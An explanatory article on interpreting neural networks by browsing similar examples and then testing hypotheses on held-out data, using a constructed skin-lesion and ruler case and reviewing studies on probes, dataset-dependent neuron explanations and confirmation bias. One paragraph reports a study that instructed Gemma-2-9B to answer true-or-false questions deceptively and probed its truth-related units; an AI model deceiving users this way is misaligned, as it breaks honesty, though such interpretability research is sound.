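# Explaining neural network features by browsing examples and testing hypotheses

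## What the method is and the terms it needs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis, through a long series of calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the millions of settings in these calculations, so the code does not show which properties of the photograph matter. One way to find out is for a person to look through examples that produce similar activity inside the network and guess what they have in common. The person then tests the guess statistically on examples that were not used to form it.

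In a constructed example, a network labels photographs of skin lesions malignant or benign. A user has 2,000 photographs that were not in its training data, along with the network's label for each. The user puts 1,000 of them into an exploration set to browse freely, and sets aside the other 1,000 as a confirmation set, to open only after writing down a hypothesis. Doctors sometimes place a small ruler beside a lesion to record its size. While browsing the exploration set, the user notices these rulers and begins to suspect that a ruler in the photograph causes the network to label the lesion malignant.

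The ruler is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a person can name and check. A feature is decisive if changing it, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the network's output. (Much of the literature also uses "feature" for something inside the network. The word for that here is "unit".)

### What the user browses

The network's own activity gives the user a better order for viewing the photographs than a random one. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every input. A photograph's embedding is the list that a chosen layer produces for it, and its neighbours are the photographs with the closest embeddings. The chosen layer produces nearly the same numbers for a photograph and its neighbours, even if they look very different to a person.

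The user can also look at the photographs that most activate a single unit. A unit is one neuron, channel or learned direction whose activation can be measured for each input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activations with a few active units out of many, and these are often easier to name than single neurons.

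### Why one stage is not enough

Browsing examples suggests explanations for a feature but doesn't measure how often those explanations are wrong. A photograph of a lesion has hundreds of nameable properties, and any handful of neighbours will share some of them by chance. Studying the handful more closely doesn't show how often randomly chosen photographs would share the same properties. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes, makes it even easier to mistake a coincidence for an explanation.

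A test has an error rate but needs a hypothesis from somewhere. The photograph arrives as pixels, with no list of its properties attached, and no statistical procedure will come up with "ruler" if nobody has thought to label rulers. Nor can the user simply run the test on the photographs that gave them the idea, because whatever coincidence caught their eye is still there. (Trying many hypotheses brings a separate problem, multiple testing: each one is another chance of a lucky result.)

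The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory from confirmatory analysis long before anyone applied the distinction to neural networks. He developed exploratory data analysis in the 1970s in reaction to a way of teaching statistics that he found "rigid, protective, and optimistic". *Exploratory Data Analysis*, his retrospective lectures of 1993, lists among the principles of exploration a willingness to notice chance occurrences alongside lasting ones. That tolerance makes exploration productive, but it also means that an exploratory finding is not enough on its own. Tukey held that "we need both exploratory and confirmatory data analysis", and that truly confirmatory work calls for data "collected (or mined)" after the question has been clearly formulated. The sealed photographs in the constructed case satisfy the "mined" version. They are somewhat weaker evidence than newly taken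 photographs, because any quirk of the clinics or cameras that affects the whole collection will appear in both halves.

Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, disputes the line between exploration and confirmation, arguing that graphs and p-values both check a model against data and belong together. This seems right as a description of what people are doing when a plot surprises them, since they had an expectation that the data contradicted. But the sealed set is still needed, because a user who picks the check after seeing the photographs can't say how often such a check would have come out the same way by luck.

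Browsing examples is also studied in neural network research as explanation by similar cases. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of four types of explanation and ranks it lowest in explanatory power, below methods that score parts of the input, methods that give a meaning to hidden units, and methods that extract logical rules. According to the survey, an explanation short of an explicit rule needs further interpretation by a person, who usually supplies it automatically. With similar cases, the person does nearly all of the interpreting. The method returns a set of pictures that the network represents similarly, and the user concludes, for example, that "they all have rulers".

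In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field had accepted too many such contributions without checking them. Their main example was the saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of an input most relevant to the output. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after all of the network's parameters were reset, so those maps could hardly describe what the network had learned. The maps still looked convincing, probably because they traced edges, which draw the human eye.

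Pictures of what a single neuron responds to can mislead in a similar way. Leavitt and Morcos describe Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A method that computes the "optimal" input for that neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates it.

They propose that researchers keep using intuition but turn it into testable hypotheses. Their example starts with a claim that no result could contradict, that neurons selective for some feature are the "foundation" of how networks function. They revise it in steps until it predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves, for example, will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are. The final version also includes a rival hypothesis with a different prediction. The paper is a position paper built on chosen case studies,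 so it shows that intuition has led researchers astray but not how often.

Practice has since moved only partway toward confirmatory analysis. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies of explainable AI still addressed exploratory analysis, leaving a gap in confirmatory work. Adding statistics to browsing does not necessarily make it confirmatory. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) gave users a visual interface and a statistical screen over many candidate directions inside a network. They likened their approach to exploratory analysis because it could weakly suggest a range of concepts but did not verify one defined in advance.

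The system *EvalRx* (2026) comes closer to the full two stages. It diagnoses the failures of AI models by turning selected observations into one to three hypotheses, each with an expected direction, a statistical test and a minimum effect. It freezes these hypotheses before the next stage uses them. For example, the idea that a model underuses short sounds counts as a diagnosis only once it specifies which cases require a short sound and which controlled change should alter the response.

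### Represented, associated, decisive

"The network looks at rulers" could mean at least three things, and a user with evidence for one can easily report another.

The weakest claim about a feature is that it is represented, meaning that someone can recover it from the numbers inside the network. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the embedding. A stronger claim is that the feature is associated with the output, meaning that the two occur together in existing examples. An association test checks this. The claim most users care about is that the feature is decisive. Checking this requires an intervention test, in which someone changes the feature and checks whether the network's response changes.

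Suppose a network sorts photographs into boats and cars. A probe can detect from the embedding whether a picture contains water, so water is represented. Nearly all the photographs that the network labels "boat" contain water, so water is also associated with the output. But when someone replaces the water with tarmac and leaves the rest of each picture unchanged, the network still labels every picture "boat", because its output depends on the shape of the hull. Water is therefore not decisive, which browsing alone would not have revealed.

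The same could be true of the ruler. If doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, rulers will appear more often beside worrying lesions, and a network that responds only to the lesion will still classify photographs with rulers as malignant more often than photographs without them.

Even the weakest claim may not hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that a probe can succeed by picking up something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common each word is. And even when the information is present, later layers may never use it.

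In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that a probe can recover information from activations that don't affect a network's answer. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each, to count black shapes, which it did without error. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from a single patch containing a shape, with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the count poorly from some patches, but replacing those patches' activations did change the answer.

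The result covers only one network and artificial images, and it concerns where the network uses the information. The number of shapes in the picture determines the output of any network that counts them correctly. A user who had probed only the final layers would have identified the right feature but been mistaken about where the network uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what can be decoded from a language model's activations and what affects its answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then took an existing probe for truth, used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activations into units, and ranked the units twice, first by how closely each unit aligned with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to that unit. Only two units appeared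 in the top 16 of both rankings.

Switching off units that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number of units. Switching off an equal number of units that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and switching off random units flipped 1%. Ranking the units on one half of the statements and measuring the effect on the other half narrowed the gap, to 12% for units high on both lists and 8.5% for units high for the probe alone. So the units the probe ranks high have some influence on the answer, but the probe's ranking is a poor guide to which units affect it most.

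Neighbouring examples have similar embeddings, so whatever they share is likely to be something the network represents. Browsing them will therefore readily turn up represented features, whether or not those features are decisive.

### The statistical terms

An invented example helps explain the terms. A network scores film reviews from negative to positive, and someone suspects that exclamation marks raise the score. They add an exclamation mark to each of 20 reviews. The score rises for 15 and falls for 5.

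The null hypothesis is the default assumption that a test can provide evidence against, here that an added exclamation mark is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), informally defines the p-value as the probability under a specified statistical model that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the one observed. If the null hypothesis holds and the reviews are independent, each of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of rises and falls across the 20 reviews is equally likely. Of these, 43,400 are at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 in either direction, which gives p = 0.041. By convention, many researchers call a result "significant" when p is at or below 0.05.

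This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true. The calculation assumed that the null hypothesis was true, so the result can't also be the probability that it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it, including that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small.

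Experienced people make these mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers. The studies differed too much to pool into a single error rate.

A p-value also doesn't measure the effect size, which is how large an effect is. In the example, the effect size could be the share of reviews whose score rises (75%) or the average change in score. If the person had edited 20,000 reviews and the score had risen in 10,200 and fallen in the rest, p would be about 0.005, much smaller than before, even though hardly anyone would care about a share of 51%. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For 15 out of 20, the 95% interval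 runs from about 51% to 91%, so 20 reviews are too few to estimate the effect size precisely.

Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If exclamation marks raised the score in 70% of all reviews, a test on 20 reviews would reach significance only about 42% of the time, and a test on 100 about 98%. A non-significant result from the smaller test would therefore be weak evidence that exclamation marks don't matter. In the constructed case, the power of an association test depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 sealed photographs contain a ruler. If only a few do, the test could easily miss a real association.

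## Choosing which examples the user sees

The user in the constructed case suspected rulers because rulers kept appearing in the photographs. Which photographs appear depends on choices made before browsing starts: the layer that supplies the embeddings, the distance measure, whether to compare whole photographs or parts, how many neighbours to show, and which dataset to search. With other settings, the same user might have suspected something else.

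### Finding the neighbours of a photograph

The choice of layer can change which training images count as neighbours. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, compared embeddings from 20 layers of ResNet18, a standard image network. Their method, EBE-DNN, finds the training images whose embeddings lie closest to that of a new image and predicts their most common label. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the neighbours from the earliest layers shared its colours and smooth surfaces but had little similarity in shape. Neighbours from the middle layers had similar bonnets, headlights and tyres. In the deepest layers, some neighbours looked quite unlike the car and shared only general vehicle properties, such as wheels. A user would probably have formed a hypothesis about colour from the early layers' neighbours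 but about headlights from the middle layers'.

Dong and colleagues also checked how often the neighbours' majority label was correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, embeddings from layers 16 and 19 gave about the same accuracy as the network itself. Accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the car's neighbours included images from several other classes. On two simpler collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the middle layers did best. The last layer is therefore not always the best choice, and even adjacent layers can behave differently. It makes sense to look at neighbours from several layers and record which layers were used, since switching layers until a pattern appears is another way of trying many hypotheses.

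The neighbours can match the network's accuracy without explaining its decisions, because their majority label and the network could be right equally often but on different images. Dong and colleagues also infer too much from the neighbours. Most of the ten layer-14 neighbours of a cat had white fur around the mouth, round faces and triangular ears, which they took as a sign that the network relies on such properties, but nearly any ten photographs of cats would include triangular ears.

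EBE-DNN measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1, when the lists point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction.

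For example, take three embeddings of two numbers each: a = (1, 2), b = (2, 4) and c = (2, 1). The cosine similarity of a and b is 1, because b is twice a, and the cosine similarity of a and c is 0.8. So b is nearer to a by cosine similarity, but c is nearer by straight-line distance (1.41 against 2.24). Dong and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because operations inside the network can rescale the numbers without changing their pattern. But cosine similarity can't distinguish a faint version of a pattern from a strong one.

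A photograph of a lesion also contains skin, hair, lighting and perhaps a ruler, all of which affect its embedding. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) presents a tool that lets a user search for one part of an image. The user draws around the part, and the tool converts the outline into a mask on the chosen layer's coarser grid. It collects the layer's activations under the mask, slides the same mask over every other image in the dataset, and ranks the resulting regions by cosine similarity to the original.

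Ulrich and Fong tried their tool on a network that diagnoses chest X-rays. When they marked the heart in an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart, the closest matches were hearts of other patients with the same condition. Across the whole dataset, X-rays showing the condition also tended to have higher similarity scores. When they marked a lung instead, the closest matches had mixed diagnoses, and scores were nearly the same with and without the condition. They concluded that the diagnosis was correlated with the heart region. They describe the tool as qualitative and recommend pairing it with quantitative analysis.

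Searching by region also separates an object from its background. In wildlife camera photographs, Ulrich and Fong found that a marked animal could match animals at other camera sites with similarities of around 0.9. When the marked region was a patch of background, only images from the same site scored above 0.7. The risk is that the user decides where to draw, so someone who already suspects rulers will mark one and find more of them. The mask also keeps its size and shape as it slides, so the tool could miss a ruler that appears much larger or at another angle.

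The number of neighbours seems to matter less than the layer. Changing the number had only a small effect on accuracy in EBE-DNN, and Dong and colleagues suggest ten for CIFAR-10 as a compromise between accuracy and how many pictures a person has to study. For someone looking for hypotheses, a short list makes coincidences more likely, while a long one includes pictures less similar to the original photograph. The search returns the requested number of neighbours even if none of them is close, so the display should include the similarity scores.

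### One neuron, three datasets

An explanation that looks convincing on one dataset may not hold on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

The top sentences for neuron 221 changed with the dataset, even though the model was not modified. Among 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. A reasonable person who saw only these would have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles, or to questions phrased in that way. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and opened with a date, such as 15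 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they were about characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked at each set of ten top sentences and recorded any pattern they noticed. They did the same for 33 random directions, each of which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and for 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the set was random.

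Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of the embedding space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within each region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. Third, the annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.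 One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Their remedy is to repeat the search on several datasets. In the hypothetical example, this would require photographs from other clinics, because the held-out half shares the quirks of the original collection.

### Four ways to lay out the examples

Users can look at an input's nearest neighbours to guess what similar inputs have in common. This works well for learning what a layer represents, but it tends to hide what would change the output, because in the deeper layers most neighbours receive the same label as the original. If all 20 neighbours of a photograph are labelled malignant, the user can see what they share but has no benign photographs to compare them with.

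A list of the highest-activating examples starts from a unit instead. It suggests a single neat concept, such as "this unit detects rulers", and hides whatever activates the unit less strongly. Critics have made this point about synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These images can miss a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. A list of the top real photographs has the same problem, and the BERT case shows how much the list also depends on the dataset.

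Sampling from the whole range of activations addresses part of this. *Leveraging dataset examples for the interpretation of back-box deep learning models*, Kherraz's 2020 master's thesis, describes a tool that arranges all the images in a dataset in a histogram by how strongly they activate a neuron. The histogram helps users form hypotheses about what makes the activation stronger or weaker, for example that it rises with the length of ruler in view. It can also reveal that a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

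Bolukbasi and colleagues took a similar but quantitative approach. They divided sentences into five groups by activation and counted the words in each. Among the Quora sentences, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. For 1.9% of the combinations of neuron and word, the count rose or fell steadily in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. So some relationships between BERT's neurons and words do hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues expect these to be hard to spot in a list of top sentences, because most sentences involve several concepts.

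Sampling the whole range often misses rare features. If a feature appears in 2% of photographs, about 82% of random samples of ten photographs will contain no example of it.

A contrast set shows similar inputs with different outputs, which draws attention to how the inputs differ. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (Schoop, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses one to help phone app designers. Its network predicts whether people will think a screen element, such as a logo, responds to tapping. For each element, the system shows the five nearest neighbours that the network predicts people will think are tappable and the five nearest that it predicts they won't.

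Of the four displays, the contrast set comes closest to suggesting decisive features, but only if the two groups are alike in other respects. For a "Dismiss" button, the tappable neighbours were all buttons and tabs, while the non-tappable ones were a mixture of text, icons and images. Schoop and colleagues think this is because the nearest non-tappable examples were much further away. Two such groups differ in so many ways that comparing them hardly narrows down which features were decisive. Schoop and colleagues also removed every example with a predicted probability between 35% and 65% to avoid confusing the designers, though a small change may matter most in cases near the dividing line.

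Thirteen professional designers tried the system, and at least five wrote favourably about the contrasting examples. One said a comparison felt like "comparing apples to oranges", and another asked to see how near each neighbour was. This feedback was about whether the examples inspired better designs, so we can't infer from it whether they led anyone to a correct explanation of the network.

A contrast set also hides any feature that both groups share. If a network labels an image malignant only when it contains skin, skin will appear in both groups, and comparing them won't reveal that the network depends on it.

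### Whether examples help people predict a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured what people learn from such displays. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of InceptionV1, an image network from 2015, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. Guessing would have given 50%.

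A follow-up with 23 people varied the number of examples. Participants were right 73% of the time with one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, which is a point in favour of showing contrasting examples.

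These figures are close to a best case. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best possible performance, so they paired a photograph from the top of the unit's activation range with one from the bottom. People also needed only to recognise which photograph resembled the examples, and could do so without knowing what part of it activated the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that knowledge in 2021. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, made two copies, and covered a different square in each. Participants, recruited online, had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Each participant saw one kind of example or none:

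| What participants saw before choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% (67% in the paper's results section) |
| Real photographs, a mixture of real and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
| No examples | 60% |

Examples of any kind helped a little, and no kind was significantly better than another. Simple rules that use no examples did nearly as well. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and scored between 68% and 73% with examples, so careless participants can't explain the low scores.

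The likely reason is that features occur together in real photographs. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and a unit that responds to dogs' faces will have very similar top examples, because photographs of one usually contain the other. The same is true of a unit that responds to rulers and one that responds to worrying lesions. But the fall from 92% to about 67% somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the covered copies sometimes differed little in activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

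Both experiments are several years old and tested units in a single network, so the percentages may not carry over to newer networks or to sparse autoencoder units. But the problem of features occurring together comes from the photographs, so using a newer network doesn't remove it.

### The case against explaining by similar cases

*Position* (Dodge, 2022) argues that designers should generally avoid explaining a decision by showing similar cases from the training data. People seem to dislike such explanations. In two studies that compared four styles of written explanation for automated decisions, participants judged this style the least fair or close to it. Dodge also reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples persuaded people to follow a system's advice, even when it was wrong, but did not improve their performance.

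His other objections concern the method itself. The same distance between examples can matter more in some places than in others, because a small step may change the label near the line where labels change but not far from it. The neighbours may also contradict the decision they are supposed to explain. In 16% of test cases in a study of reoffending predictions that Dodge co-authored, fewer than half of the people with identical recorded features had the label in question. Finally, the method requires access to the data and permission to show it, which would be an obstacle with medical photographs such as those in the constructed case.

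How far these objections apply here depends on what the examples are for. The fairness ratings came from people judging whether a decision was justified, but someone looking for hypotheses doesn't need to find the examples fair. The contradictory cases came from comparing recorded facts about people, whereas neighbours in an embedding are at least close in the numbers the network computes. The objection about distance still holds for embeddings and is a good reason to add a contrast set. Van der Waa's finding is the most serious for users of this method, because people who find wrong advice more persuasive when it comes with examples may also find wrong hypotheses more persuasive.

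*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) provides some evidence on the other side. It introduces two methods that mark the parts of an image that matter most to the network's label and link them to similar parts of its neighbours. In one example, a network labelled a zebra "fence", and the marked parts were blue background and grass, which suggests a specific hypothesis about what went wrong. In a user study with ambiguous images, examples with marked parts gave people a better-calibrated sense of whether the network's label was correct, but unmarked examples did not.

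Kenny and colleagues also checked whether the marked parts mattered to the network. They covered such parts in the training images, trained the network a little further, and measured its accuracy. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy fell to about 46%, compared with 62% when they covered random parts. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, the two accuracies were closer, at 66% and 68%. So marking parts can help the user understand the network, but how much it helps varies a great deal between datasets.

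### Twelve rulers among twenty neighbours

In the constructed case, the user picks a photograph that shows a ruler and that the network labels malignant, then looks at its 20 nearest neighbours in the exploration set. Twelve of them show a ruler, which looks like a lot, and the user wants to know how surprising that is.

The answer depends on the base rate, meaning how common rulers are in the photographs used for comparison. Rulers appear in 20% of all the photographs in the exploration set, so 20 photographs drawn at random would include four on average. The probability of drawing 12 or more is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

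P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 12 to 20, ≈ 0.0001.

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 photographs show a ruler.

But most neighbours of a photograph labelled malignant will also be labelled malignant, and rulers are more common in those photographs, at 31%. Replacing 0.2 with 0.31 and 0.8 with 0.69 gives about 0.007, nearly 70 times as large. Much of the apparent surprise came from comparing the neighbours with the wrong group.

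Even 0.007 is not a valid p-value, because the formula assumes that each photograph is an independent random draw, but the search chose photographs for their similarity to one with a ruler. If the embedding represents rulers at all, the neighbours will tend to show rulers, whether or not rulers affect the diagnosis. The same would happen if the embedding represented something that accompanies rulers, such as close-up framing or the lighting in one clinic.

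The neighbours may also be near-duplicates. Suppose the 12 photographs with rulers showed only four lesions, each photographed three times, and the other eight photographs showed eight different lesions. The user would then have seen 12 lesions, four of them with rulers. With a 20% base rate, the probability of four or more out of 12 is about 0.21, so this result would not be surprising. Removing duplicates would fix that problem, but the photographs would still have been selected for likeness, and the user would still be testing the idea on the photographs that suggested it. At this stage, it makes sense to record the count, 12 of 20, next to both base rates and without a p-value.

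## Forming a hypothesis and writing it down so that it can fail

In the constructed case, 12 of the 20 neighbours show a ruler, and the user first thinks of the name "ruler". But "measuring scale", "object with a straight edge" or "close-up" would fit those photographs about as well. Each name covers a slightly different set of photographs, so a test could support one and refute another. The user therefore has to choose a name, and decide what would count against it, before opening the sealed photographs.

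### From a group of pictures to a name

People often name a feature by grouping pictures that seem to belong together, then describing the group in a word or two. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, studied how five people did this for a network that identifies birds. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small additional network to reproduce the original network's score from five units instead of 4,096, with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the units that together supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, and made a heat map for each unit showing the part of the picture that activated it. Participants saw all the heat maps for a species together, sorted them into groups and named the groups. They were not shown which unit a map came from, and could leave out any map that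 made no sense to them.

For most species, the five people left between 20% and 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the second most common was that nobody did. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard such maps as possible warnings about the network, and a user who looks only at easily named groups would miss them.

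Participants also agreed fairly well on the groups. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups of two participants one to one, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one participant's group could match several of the other's. Participants agreed less on the names. Weighted by size, only 57% of the matched groups had names with the same meaning, although in 98% one name at least covered part of the other, as "wing" covers "open wing". One participant's "eye" overlapped with another's "head", "eye" and "head and wing". So two users can agree on which pictures belong together and still form different hypotheses.

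A name can also be too coarse to test. When one participant's names were used to explain the network's classifications of the black-capped vireo, the explanation for 88% of the photographs was the single word "eye". This bird has a dark head and white rings around its eyes, so "eye" might refer to the iris, the ring, or the contrast between the ring and the head. Changing the colour of the iris and seeing no effect would test only the first of these. Names also varied within a unit. On average, a unit's most common name applied to only about half of its named maps.

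### Where confirmation bias comes in

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and they announced their answer once they felt sure. A typical student guessed "numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" both times, and announced the guess. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students gave it as their first answer.

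The user in the constructed case could make the same mistake. Suppose the network responds to any man-made object beside the lesion, including coins and stickers. If the user searches for more photographs with rulers, nearly all of them will fit the ruler hypothesis, just as nearly every proposal in Wason's task got a "yes". The user would find the error only by looking at photographs for which the hypothesis predicts no effect, such as a lesion beside a coin.

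In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called this habit of examining cases in which the hypothesis predicts the effect positive testing. They argued that it is often a sensible strategy and shouldn't be equated with confirmation bias. It fails in Wason's task because the typical guess lies entirely inside the true rule, so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule. In many other situations, positive tests are the quickest way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong.

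For example, suppose a network labels 100 of 1,000 aerial photographs of houses "expensive", and a user suspects that it responds to swimming pools. Pools appear in 100 of the photographs, and the network labels 60 of those expensive. That leaves 40 photographs with a pool but no "expensive" label, and 40 with the label but no pool. A random photograph with a pool therefore has a 40% chance of contradicting the hypothesis, compared with about 4% (40 in 900) for one without a pool. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests have this advantage when the effect occurs in fewer than half of all cases and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as the effect does.

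Many features that people can name are rare, so looking at more photographs with rulers is a reasonable start, but it isn't enough on its own. The user can cover the case that Wason's students missed by also running a few searches for similar lesions without a ruler and for lesions beside other objects.

Confirmation bias can affect what the user notices before any search. Someone who has read about networks that respond to rulers will probably notice the rulers on a page of photographs before they notice the lighting. It can also affect how the user labels doubtful cases afterwards. If half a plastic strip is visible at the edge of a photograph, a user who knows the network labelled the photograph malignant will be more inclined to count the strip as a ruler.

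### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

People also tend to accept an explanation they have no particular reason to doubt. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each to compare four ways of explaining an image network's predictions. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps showing which parts of the picture count towards a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to parts of training photographs, which closely resembles browsing by similar cases.

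In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Most of the photographs were of bird species that non-experts would struggle to tell apart, and the rest came from ImageNet. The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed:

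| Explanation and photographs | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66% | 64% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the results in the right-hand column to confirmation bias. This goes a little beyond the data, because no group judged predictions without explanations. They left this group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. Participants may have expected a computer to be right more often than not. Still, the explanations of wrong predictions clearly did not seem wrong to most participants, and someone browsing examples for a hypothesis relies on the same kind of impression.

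In a different task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and were asked to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues designed it partly to reduce confirmation bias, since people have to compare explanations instead of approving a single one. Someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. For bird photographs that the network had identified correctly, participants picked the right option 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, which is when people most need help, they scored 26% with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet, so the explanations hardly improved on guessing.

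Participants also rated how similar the matched picture parts looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's own similarity scores was 0.06, close to zero. When someone names a group of neighbours, the similarity they see may therefore not be what brought the pictures together. A feeling of understanding is also a weak guide. Participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", then lowered the rating after seeing their scores.

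The participants were not experts and had no stake in the answers. A dermatologist might do better on familiar material, but would also bring stronger expectations about what a network should respond to.

### Turning a hunch into a condition and a prediction

*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) addresses those expectations. It describes a clinician who looks at a few heat maps from a network that diagnoses metabolic disorders. The maps highlight fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and assumes that the network has learned to recognise it, but a few heat maps cannot rule out other possibilities.

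Their remedy is to write the hunch in the form "if A, then B". Condition A selects the inputs to which the hypothesis applies, and B states what the explanation should look like for those inputs. For a network that rates road scenes as safe or dangerous, A could be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B could be "at least 80% of the contribution to the output comes from the area of the crossing". Cinà and colleagues measure contributions with SHAP, a widely used method that divides credit for an output among the parts of the input. The simplest score for the hypothesis is then its validity, a measure they take from earlier work:

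validity = P(B holds | A holds),

which is the share of applicable inputs that behave as predicted.

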